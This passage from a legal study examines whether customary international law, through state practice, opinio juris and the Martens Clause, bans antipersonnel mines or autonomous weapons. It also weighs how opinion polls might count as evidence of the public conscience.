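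Public feeling was much stronger against mines than against lasers, and governments did far more about it. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. Yet the ICRC study found a customary ban on blinding lasers but not on antipersonnel mines. Its Rule 81 requires only that armies take particular care to limit the indiscriminate effects of mines, though the editors thought a duty to eliminate the weapons was emerging.

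The difference lies mainly in which states stayed outside the treaties. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and the United States argued that it still needed mines in Korea. Even so, American conduct came close to what the treaty requires. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), the United States used antipersonnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002. It made no new ones and supplied none to other countries until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

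That restraint was a matter of policy, though someone counting acts alone might have seen custom forming in it. Successive presidents loosened and tightened the policy as they chose. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy with no geographic limits, under which commanders could decide where to use mines that deactivate themselves or lose power after a time. A government that thought itself bound by custom would have had to explain why the law had changed or did not apply.

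### Leaving the treaty

Before five European states left, the landmine treaty had 166 parties and 31 countries remained outside it, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). In March 2025 ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of the threat from Russia, and Finland soon followed. All five gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, starting a six-month waiting period. The three Baltic states left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland left early in 2026, Poland on 20 February. Human Rights Watch, in *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), objected that the withdrawals put civilians at risk. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

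Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension, so Ukraine remains bound by it. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists Ukraine with Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as countries that had recently used antipersonnel mines. It reports that 162 countries are still bound by the treaty, after Lebanon joined.

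A state that leaves a treaty is still bound by any customary rule with the same content. If custom already banned antipersonnel mines, the five countries would have gained no legal freedom by leaving. Their governments evidently thought that only the treaty stopped them from having mines. Their earlier restraint is therefore poor evidence of custom, as the International Court of Justice's 1969 approach to treaty members would suggest.

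The remaining members' response also suggests that they did not see the ban as customary law. At their meeting in December 2025 they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, thought this too weak, but its complaint was that the text understated the damage to the treaty's aims. At the same meeting members told Ukraine that its obligations continued. Governments that believed in a customary ban could have told the five departing states that they also remained bound, but the final report did not say this.

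Five departures from a treaty with more than 160 members do not show that most governments have changed their minds. But these five have an unusually strong claim to be specially affected, because they lie on or near Russia's border and think they might have to fight there. Countries such as Cambodia, where old mines still make land dangerous, have at least as strong a claim, and theirs favors a ban. A customary ban would need acceptance from both groups, and the withdrawals make that less likely than it was in 1997.

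The departing states are still bound by some rules on mines. They may not direct mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately, and under the ICRC's reading of custom they must take particular care wherever they use them. These rules still allow a government to mine a border it expects an army to cross. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, about 84 percent of them civilians.

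## Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system uses sensors and software to attack targets without a person choosing them at that moment, much as an antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it. Warships have for decades carried guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles on their own, because a sailor would react too slowly. Cheap drones and image recognition have since made it possible to send autonomous weapons after vehicles and people on land.

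Critics who call autonomous weapons unlawful may be making one of two claims. The first is that the laws of war already forbid an attack that nobody can adequately control. The second is that the law forbids the weapon itself, or at least any version that targets people, however carefully an army uses it. Almost every government accepts something close to the first claim. The second would require a new rule of customary law, or a stronger reading of the Martens Clause than any court has applied to a weapon.

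### The campaign's argument from the Martens Clause

*Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, uses the Martens Clause to argue for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. At the time, Human Rights Watch believed that such weapons did not yet exist, though armies were investing in them.

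The laws of war require every attacker to tell civilians from soldiers and to avoid excessive civilian harm. But no treaty deals specifically with machines that decide when to use force, and the drafters of the 1949 Geneva Conventions could not have foreseen them. Because the Martens Clause protects people in cases that treaties do not cover, Human Rights Watch concluded that states must judge these weapons by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

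On humanity, Human Rights Watch argued that people treat each other humanely because they feel compassion, can judge unfamiliar situations and mostly resist killing, and that a machine can do none of this. It added that even a machine that reliably protected life would violate human dignity, because it could not appreciate the value of the life it took. As evidence of public conscience, it cited opinion surveys, open letters from experts and the positions of governments. By July 2018, 26 states supported a preemptive ban, and more than 100 wanted some legally binding instrument. Almost every state that spoke at a meeting in Geneva that April stressed human control over the use of force, which Human Rights Watch considered "effectively equivalent" to wanting a ban on weapons without such control.

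The dignity objection is the strongest because better software would not resolve it. The compassion objection depends on comparing machines with soldiers, who also kill out of fear and anger. But the dignity objection is hard to limit to new weapons, since a shell fired at a map reference cannot appreciate the value of a life either. Campaigners can reply that a person decided to fire the shell at that place and time. But nobody makes that decision when a mine explodes, and customary international law still does not ban antipersonnel mines.

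The evidence of governments' views is also weaker than it looks. About four times as many states wanted a binding instrument as wanted a ban, so many of those seeking an instrument may have wanted only limits on the weapons. A government can insist on human control and still believe that a commander exercises it by choosing where and when to launch.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that experts disagree about the legal force of the clause, but claimed that it at least gives states factors to consider and a moral standard for judging the weapon. It concluded that states should adopt a treaty, not that the weapons were already illegal. It also advised governments to express their opposition on legal and moral grounds "in order further to develop the existing public conscience". Human Rights Watch quotes a 2017 paper for the Geneva talks in which Switzerland went slightly further, saying that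 the clause might "imply positive obligations" where military action would have untenable humanitarian consequences.

### Replies from the military powers

Russia answered this line of argument on 1 November 2023 in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. According to the official record, UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), the Russian delegate saw no reason to regard humanity, public conscience and human rights as "the absolute and sole condition" for restricting or prohibiting a type of weapon. He said that existing law fully applied to autonomous weapons and did not need updating. Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium, and he argued that the weapons could make fewer mistakes than human operators.

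Russia's view that public conscience cannot be the sole condition for banning autonomous weapons is milder than its argument to the International Court of Justice in the nuclear weapons case, where it called the Martens Clause redundant. Under the milder view, conscience may still be one consideration among several. Russia is right that conscience is not enough by itself under current law, since no court has outlawed a weapon on the basis of the clause alone.

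The United States already favored the cautious reading of the clause, as only a reminder to states that custom still applies. On autonomous weapons it has relied mainly on the ordinary rules. The Defense Department's law of war manual says that no rule specifically prohibits autonomy in weapons and that the rules on attacks bind people, not machines. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials argued that autonomous functions could protect civilians, for example by making munitions destroy themselves if they miss their target. At the 2023 meeting the American delegate said the time was "not right" to negotiate a binding instrument. She preferred draft articles explaining how existing law applies, which the United States had submitted that March with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain.

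China announced in 2018 that it favored banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover only weapons that kill indiscriminately and cannot be switched off. Existing law already forbids such weapons, so China would give up very little. India voted against the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), an Austrian news report, lists India with the United States, Russia and Israel as the states opposing binding rules.

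These replies do not rule out a more modest use of the clause, like the Yugoslavia tribunal's when it interpreted an attacker's discretion narrowly. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. If it is unclear what is feasible, a judge could invoke humanity and the public conscience to hold that an army able to keep a person watching the video feed must do so. That would make an accepted rule stricter without banning any weapon, and it is probably the most a court would do with the clause.

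### What the law already requires

Suppose a commander releases a drone over a town and sets it to spend the next six hours attacking anything its software classifies as a military truck. Under the laws of war, she must do everything feasible to check that the targets are military. She must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and she must call off the attack if she learns that it would be. But she does not know which vehicles the drone will find, who will be standing beside them or whether one of them is a baker's van. Since she cannot make the judgments the law requires, the launch is unlawful even if the drone hits only army trucks.

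If she releases the same drone for ten minutes over open sea where the only vessels are enemy warships, she can make all those judgments in advance. So the degree of control the law requires depends on the target, the area, the time and how predictable the weapon is, and the law does not require a person to approve each strike.

Governments have explicitly accepted most of this. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted eleven guiding principles by consensus. They agreed that the laws of war apply fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In 2023 the convention's expert group agreed that states must not use such a weapon if it cannot be used in compliance with the law, and that control is needed to uphold the rules on distinguishing civilians, avoiding excessive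 harm and taking precautions.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel were all part of that consensus. Their agreement is good evidence of opinio juris because it links control to legal duties rather than to policy or decency. Some of these states were restating duties they had already accepted in Additional Protocol I, which would make their words weaker evidence of custom. But the United States, India and Israel have never joined the Protocol, so these duties bind them mainly through custom.

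In November 2025, Iran's delegate told the First Committee that it would be premature to claim that international law fully applied to AI, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). He was discussing military AI in general, not the rules for launching an attack.

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, mainly because such weapons would strike indiscriminately. This prohibition largely restates existing law. The ICRC also asked states to adopt a new rule against using autonomous weapons on people, citing ethical concerns as well as the protection of civilians and of soldiers who have surrendered or are wounded. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on targets, duration, area and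 scale.

Its later appeals have also been more moral than legal. In August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross again called for binding rules and warned of being "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has passed one every year since, with very large majorities.

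| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The 2024 figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024), and the 2025 figures come from the UN's record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In the latest vote, held in the First Committee in October 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The committee votes in the previous three years had 164, 161 and 156 states in favor, so support has been broad but has not grown.

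These majorities are much larger than those that condemned nuclear weapons, but they supported much weaker texts. The Assembly has never declared the use of autonomous weapons contrary to international law. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York. In the 2024 text, states described "serious challenges and concerns" from humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical perspectives, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*.

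In 2025 the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons and expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, it also called on the Geneva expert group to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". By the International Law Commission's criteria, this is mostly policy language. The only legal statement is that existing law applies, which supports the first claim but not the second.

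The United States voted for the 2023 resolution but told the committee that it was too early for a treaty and that it did not support a process parallel to the one in Geneva. A government that votes yes on those terms is not accepting a new legal duty. Russia voted no partly because it thought the sponsors wanted to move the subject out of Geneva, where every party has a veto. Iran abstained, complaining that the text did not define the weapons and that human rights had no place in it.

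In 2025, the United States voted against a related resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, after supporting a similar text in 2024 (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. The United States objected to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime". This is a political reason, not a view about what the law is.

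Russia's delegate objected that the resolution's criteria for responsible use, under which military AI should be human-centered, reliable and trustworthy, were "not known to international humanitarian law". He also dismissed the New York consultations of May 2025 as a repetition of well-known positions by a limited number of states. The first remark is useful evidence against a separate customary duty of human control, because a leading military power publicly denied that the law contains one.

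### National rules and use in war

National policies on human control differ more than they first appear to. The US Defense Department first issued a directive on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, though the department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. American officials have explained that human judgment can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

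Britain promised in 2022 to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Many other governments speak of meaningful human control, and some mean that a person should be able to supervise the weapon and stop it. These positions all require a person to make a responsible decision before force is used, but they differ on whether this must happen before each strike. Under the reasoning in the *Asylum Case*, a court could not turn these phrases into a duty to keep a person in charge of every shot.

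The directives have the other common weakness of national policy, which is that it can change. The American directive requires people to follow the law of war when they use weapons, but the Pentagon presents human judgment as its own policy, which it can revise. It has already changed its landmine policy quickly.

Weapons reviews are better evidence of legal belief. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and the United States, which is not a party, has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. A government that reviews an autonomous weapon accepts that existing law limits the weapon, but also assumes that it may be lawful. Few states publish their reviews, so most reviews add nothing to customary law.

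There is now plenty of visible conduct involving autonomous weapons. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and use force without human intervention. Deen's *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026) describes growing deployment, particularly of drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in 2020. The panel said the drones were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but it did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. It objected to their delivery as a breach of the UN arms embargo.

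Some of this evidence concerns systems that fall outside governments' usual definition of autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, many drones have software that steers them through the last part of the flight, so that they still reach their targets if jamming cuts the radio link, but a pilot has usually already picked the target. Press reports about Israel's war in Gaza dealt largely with programs that recommended targets for officers to approve. Stop Killer Robots counts these programs as part of the problem, and the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* quotes its view that the war has shown the harm of speeding up violence through AI. An officer who approves a recommendation in seconds may exercise very little judgment, but the ordinary duty to verify targets would cover that officer and a ban on autonomous weapons would not.

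The clearest cases of full autonomy are two older kinds of weapon, ships' guns that shoot down missiles and Israeli loitering munitions that search for enemy radars and dive into them. States have used, bought and exported such weapons for decades, and the campaign against autonomous weapons has mostly focused on those that attack people. This record rules out a customary ban on every weapon that fits the usual definition of autonomous.

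The record of state practice is thinner and more secret for weapons that select people as targets. A binding rule might still be possible, but no state that has these weapons has visibly renounced them. Most governments that want a ban have not given up anything, because they were not building such weapons. States banned blinding lasers before armies came to depend on them, but the chance to do the same with autonomous weapons has probably passed.

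### Geneva, November 2026

The convention's expert group did the preparatory work for the November 2026 conference under a 2023 mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, as chair, produced successive drafts that diplomats called the rolling text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks the growing support for this text. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating, and by September 2026 more than 70 took that view. That month the parties agreed on a text defining the weapons, but only after the United States and Russia had weakened it.

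In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the review conference that followed in detail and plainly sympathizes with the states that wanted a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Early in the week, a clear majority nevertheless supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them.

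By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that delegations dispute. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the supporters made repeated concessions. The "framework protocol" on the screen that afternoon became a protocol, then an instrument with the presumption of a protocol, and finally an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements.

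At about two on Saturday morning, the draft text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation had said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By half past three both phrases were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028 and to decide later whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold judges that Russia and the United States each kept a veto over any binding rule.

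States' statements in Geneva matter more for a customary rule than the mandate they adopted, because a text whose legal force remains open cannot by itself show that anyone accepts a duty. Nearly a hundred governments showed that they want law on the subject, but Russia and the United States, two of the states with the most advanced weapons, would not accept even a commitment to negotiate prohibitions. The majority can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did, but Russia and the United States could stay outside it.

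### Whether asking for a treaty concedes that there is no rule

The American argument about blinding lasers, that a new rule would be unnecessary if they were already forbidden, also applies to autonomous weapons. Supporters of a protocol have made this argument easier to use. In Geneva, most governments said the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, which a court could fairly read as an admission that the law has a gap.

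But states also write treaties to confirm what they already regard as law. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, then add duties to prevent and punish it. A government may want a treaty because it needs precise definitions, inspections or penalties, which custom does not easily supply. Negotiation can also help a rule form, because states that arrive with uncertain views may settle on a common text and then treat it as law whether or not they have ratified it.

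Which description fits depends on the part of the proposal. Løvold reports that on Thursday a heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Supporters of the treaty understandably saw this as weakening it. But the wording helps a lawyer trying to show that a customary rule exists, because a state that agrees to codify a rule concedes that the rule already exists. By insisting that any instrument should restate present law, the United States strengthened the evidence that present law limits these weapons, while the supporters' calls for new prohibitions strengthened the evidence that those prohibitions are new.

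To get a treaty, campaigners have to persuade governments that the current rules are inadequate, but to establish custom, they would have to persuade them that those rules already forbid the conduct. They could avoid this conflict by asking for a treaty that confirms and enforces the existing ban on uncontrolled attacks, while openly asking for a new ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposals come fairly close to this.

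One can still argue that the second rule is forming, because support for a binding instrument has lasted for years and includes states from every region. The short time would not prevent a rule from forming, but the practice of specially affected states would have to support it. These states must include the countries that build and use autonomous weapons and the countries where they are used. Ukraine and Russia belong to both groups. Armies field more of these weapons each year, so practice is moving away from the proposed rule.

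### Practice and legal belief for each claim

The law already forbids uncontrolled attacks, and both legal belief and state practice support this. Evidence of legal belief includes the principles of 2019, the expert group's conclusions of 2023, and repeated statements by the United States and Russia that existing law applies in full. Evidence of practice includes decades of military manuals, training and legal reviews that apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions to every kind of weapon. Indiscriminate attacks are common in war, but governments deny them or call them mistakes, and hardly any claim a right to them. The duty to keep enough control therefore binds every state, though only as a consequence of these older rules. Its exact limits are uncertain because governments have not settled how long a weapon may search or how large an area it may cover, and the Martens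 Clause could help a court decide these questions.

A customary ban requires both general practice and legal belief, and a ban on autonomous weapons has neither. States do not generally abstain from these weapons, and most of those that do had none to give up. Even states that want a ban usually ask for one rather than say it already exists, so legal belief is missing too. Russia has denied that any new rule is needed, and the United States, India and Israel have resisted binding ones. A narrower ban on autonomous weapons that target people has better prospects, since governments have been less willing to defend that use in public. It would still need a few of the states that can build such weapons to refrain from using them and to cite the law as their reason.

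## What opinion surveys can show about the public conscience

Human Rights Watch has cited opinion surveys as part of its evidence that the public conscience rejects autonomous weapons. A good survey is better evidence than a petition like the one campaigners sent to the International Court of Justice, because pollsters also interview people who disagree or do not care. A judge applying the Martens Clause would still have to decide whether the answers express conscience, and whose conscience they express.

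### Surveys on autonomous weapons

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether machines that kill on their own repelled people as much as campaigners believed. The polling firm YouGov put Carpenter's questions to 1,000 Americans. According to Duck of Minerva's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013), 55 percent opposed such weapons, 26 percent favored them and 18 percent were unsure. The campaign for a ban had the support of 53 percent. Soldiers, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more than others did.

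The polling company Ipsos has asked people in many countries the same question three times, twice for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It told them that the UN was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that could select and attack targets on their own, explained how these differ from drones, and asked how they felt about using them in war. Opposition was 56 percent in January 2017 and 61 percent in both late 2018 and the winter of 2020–21, when Ipsos interviewed 20,505 adults in 28 countries. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) puts support in the third survey at 21 percent. Opponents outnumbered supporters in every country except India, where 56 percent were in favor. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) also gives a figure of 75 percent opposed, which leaves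 out everyone who was unsure.

Governments often disagreed with the people polled. In the 2018 round of polling, 52 percent of Americans and 59 percent of Russians opposed lethal autonomous weapons, according to Ipsos' 2019 news release. Their governments later became the main opponents of a treaty.

The most recent large survey covers a wider range of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, who rated six uses early in 2026. The uses ranged from reading satellite images to a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defense system was the least accepted use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People were fairly comfortable with the other five uses.

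### Surveys on AI in general

Americans are also uneasy about AI outside war. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of adults said the pace was too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

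Jungherr and colleagues also asked people in their nine countries about AI in general. Americans gave an average of 5.59 out of 7 to the statement that unchecked AI development could threaten humanity's existence, and averages in the six European countries ranged from 4.85 in Italy to 5.65 in France. Hopes for AI's benefits averaged 5.00 in Taiwan and between 4.11 and 4.69 in the European countries.

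The opinions in these polls are not specific enough to form a legal rule. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast has not specified what any state must stop doing. Fear for human survival could lead one person to want a treaty and another to want their own country to build the most powerful systems first. The wish for human control comes closer to a rule, but it leaves open which decisions people must control and how.

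### Moral conviction or mere dislike

People can oppose a weapon for reasons that have little to do with conscience, such as its cost or a fear that it will malfunction. In 2020 Ipsos asked opponents of autonomous weapons what concerned them and let them choose several answers. Two-thirds said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent thought they would be unaccountable, and 42 percent worried about technical failures. Opponents made up 61 percent of the sample, so about 40 percent of everyone polled gave the moral reason. Far fewer, 24 percent of opponents or about 15 percent of everyone polled, said the weapons would be illegal.

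Carpenter thinks pollsters should ask people to explain their views in their own words and count only moral reasons as evidence of conscience. In a 2013 survey, many opponents of autonomous weapons wrote simply that killing should be left to humans, an attitude Carpenter called "human nationalism" in a later Duck of Minerva post. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops. Carpenter concluded that public opinion might be divided but the public conscience clearly favored caution.

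Asking people for their reasons is an improvement, but sorting those reasons requires judgment. Carpenter's method counts wanting soldiers to come home alive as a practical reason, though it can also be a moral one. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argued that the Martens Clause does not rule out weighing consequences, so a person who accepts autonomous weapons because they might spare civilians could also be following conscience. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that moral conviction was common among Americans but that some attitudes depended on expected results, especially the protection of civilians.

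### How the question changes the answer

*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz 2016) reports an earlier experiment on the effect of context. Among Americans who were asked a plain question much like Carpenter's, 48 percent opposed autonomous weapons and 38 percent supported them. Others first read a scenario, such as one in which the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in conflict with the Martens Clause.

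Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that leading questions can produce almost any answer. None of the experiment's scenarios described the weapons running amok or killing civilians, so it could mostly push opinion one way. Carpenter compared opinion on the weapons with opinion on torture. More Americans accept torture if a pollster tells them to assume it will stop a bomb, but a majority opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency. In Carpenter's view, conscience holds people back when their interests pull the other way, and the experiment measured only how many people give in.

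Horowitz (2016) answered in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that he had wanted to learn how easily arguments could change opinion, and had not claimed to measure conscience. He left out unfavorable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed to autonomous weapons. He added that most people know little about the subject and may form an opinion only when a pollster asks. A plain question is also biased, since a pacifist will reject an autonomous weapon because it is a weapon.

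Carpenter is right that people whose views shift under pressure may still have a moral objection. But a ban has to hold when a government believes the weapon would save its own troops, so Horowitz's scenarios test the situation that matters most for a ban.

A later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, added the missing information about civilians. In 2022, its 999 American participants read about a UN-backed force deciding how to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and one whose software does. With no further information, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. Among participants told that the piloted drone was slightly more likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times as high as among those told that the risks were equal. A larger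 difference in risk had little further effect. A promise that officers would answer for unlawful deaths did not noticeably change preferences.

A separate group of 300 people guessed, on average, that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 percent of the time and the piloted one 37 percent. Much of the opposition therefore seems to depend on a belief about accuracy that better software could overturn. Some of the opposition does not depend on that belief, because people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot.

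Polls on national policy show the same sensitivity. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll that asked Americans about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, then asked again on the assumption that other countries had developed them first. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults for ITIF, a technology policy institute, in February 2026, during a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports the results.

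| Question to Americans | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US develop AI-enabled autonomous weapons? | 39% for, 48% against | Vigers and Lall |
| Should it do so if other countries develop them first? | 53% for, 32% against | Vigers and Lall |
| Should a human always make the final decision to use lethal force? | 79% yes | ITIF |
| Should the US develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons? | 21% for; 49% would only research them | ITIF |

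A campaigner could accurately quote the third row, and a defense ministry could accurately quote the second. People also seem to hold both views at once. On Jungherr and colleagues' seven-point scale, Americans gave an average of 6.05 to the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control. The same sample gave an average of 4.31 to the automatic defense system, which makes such decisions. The system's defensive purpose may explain part of the gap. The survey cannot settle whether the general principle or the exception is the dictate of conscience, so a court would have to decide.

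### Which public counts

The Martens Clause protects people everywhere, so the relevant public is presumably all of humanity, which no poll has sampled. In ten of the 28 countries in the 2021 Ipsos survey, including China, India and Russia, respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the general population. Ipsos interviewed 500 people each in India and Norway, though India has more than 200 times as many inhabitants. Jungherr and colleagues left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, and several that build military AI, including Russia, Israel and India. People in a town under drone attack have the most at stake in the rule and are among the hardest to poll.

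One argument for relying on polls is that they find similar opinions in very different countries. In 2018 opposition to autonomous weapons reached 78 percent in Turkey, 74 percent in South Korea, 73 percent in Colombia and 72 percent in Germany. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, compared the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. People in all four countries reacted similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, though support was higher in China. In the nine-country survey, differences between countries accounted for only about five percent of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was among people in the same country.

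This agreement about machines that kill without human control is the best evidence in the surveys for a shared conscience. Agreement is weaker on AI in general, with people in Taiwan expecting more benefit from it than Europeans do. Even on weapons, India is a large exception, and public opinion there matches government policy.

### Opinions that change

Public conscience has to mean more than what a majority feels in a given year, or the law would change with the news. Opposition to autonomous weapons was steady in Ipsos surveys between 2018 and 2021, but those surveys ended before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made drones an everyday part of war. Opinion may also be unsettled because many people have not followed the issue. In a February 2026 Morning Consult poll, 56 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

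The experiments suggest that people can change their opinion without changing their values. People who switch to the autonomous drone because it kills fewer civilians have kept their concern for civilians and changed their minds about a fact. That concern is the most stable attitude the surveys have found, and the laws of war already reflect it. The belief that a machine must never decide to kill, however accurate, would support a new rule. Many people hold that belief in the abstract, but they give it up more readily than their concern for civilians when they have to choose.

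### Sparrow's case for deliberation

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised several of these doubts in *Ethics as a source of law* (2017), an essay for an ICRC blog. Sparrow still defended reading the Martens Clause as making conscience a source of law in its own right, and tried to answer the objection that nobody can say what conscience dictates.

Sparrow distinguished "the conscience of the public", a sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", the result of open debate. People who want to convince others have to give reasons that others can accept, and this moves them from their own interests toward the common good. The more perspectives the debate includes, the more confidence its conclusions deserve. Sparrow did not want to leave the matter to experts, because those who know most about new weapons tend to come from the countries building them and are often close to the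 military. He did not claim that such a debate had already condemned autonomous weapons.

Deliberative panels are a practical version of this idea. Organizers choose a few hundred people at random, give them balanced briefings, let them question experts from each side and discuss the issue, and record their views before and after. Such a panel would address the complaint that respondents know too little. It could also show whether people still object to machine killing after learning that a machine might be more accurate. Agreement among panels in many countries, including countries under attack, would be much better evidence of a public conscience than any existing poll.

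A panel would not resolve the legal difficulty. Someone has to choose the briefing material, decide when the debate has finished and say what it concluded, and the clause gives nobody that job. Governments could also fairly ask why a few hundred citizens should bind states that rejected the same rule in Geneva. Sparrow gives reasons to respect the results of a good debate, but those reasons are not enough to make the results law.

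### What a poll can do in law

Even a well-designed poll is neither state practice nor opinio juris, because its respondents do not speak for their states. Polls can affect the law in more limited ways.

Surveys can influence governments, whose words and conduct do count toward customary law. Human Rights Watch released *Europe poll supports killer robots ban* (2019) on the day that treaty members met in Geneva, and used it to argue that almost three in four people in ten European countries wanted their governments to work for a treaty. Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance makes military officers wary of recommending force. The effect has limits, as the Russian and American positions show. A government that follows the polls also adds to customary law only if it presents its conduct as legally required.

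A poll can also support one interpretation of an existing rule over another. For example, judges who follow the Yugoslavia tribunal's method might consult polls when deciding whether an army must keep a person watching a drone's video feed. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75 percent of respondents wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. An advocacy group commissioned that poll, so the judges should check the wording of its questions, but similar results from several countries would be a better guide than their own sense of what shocks people.

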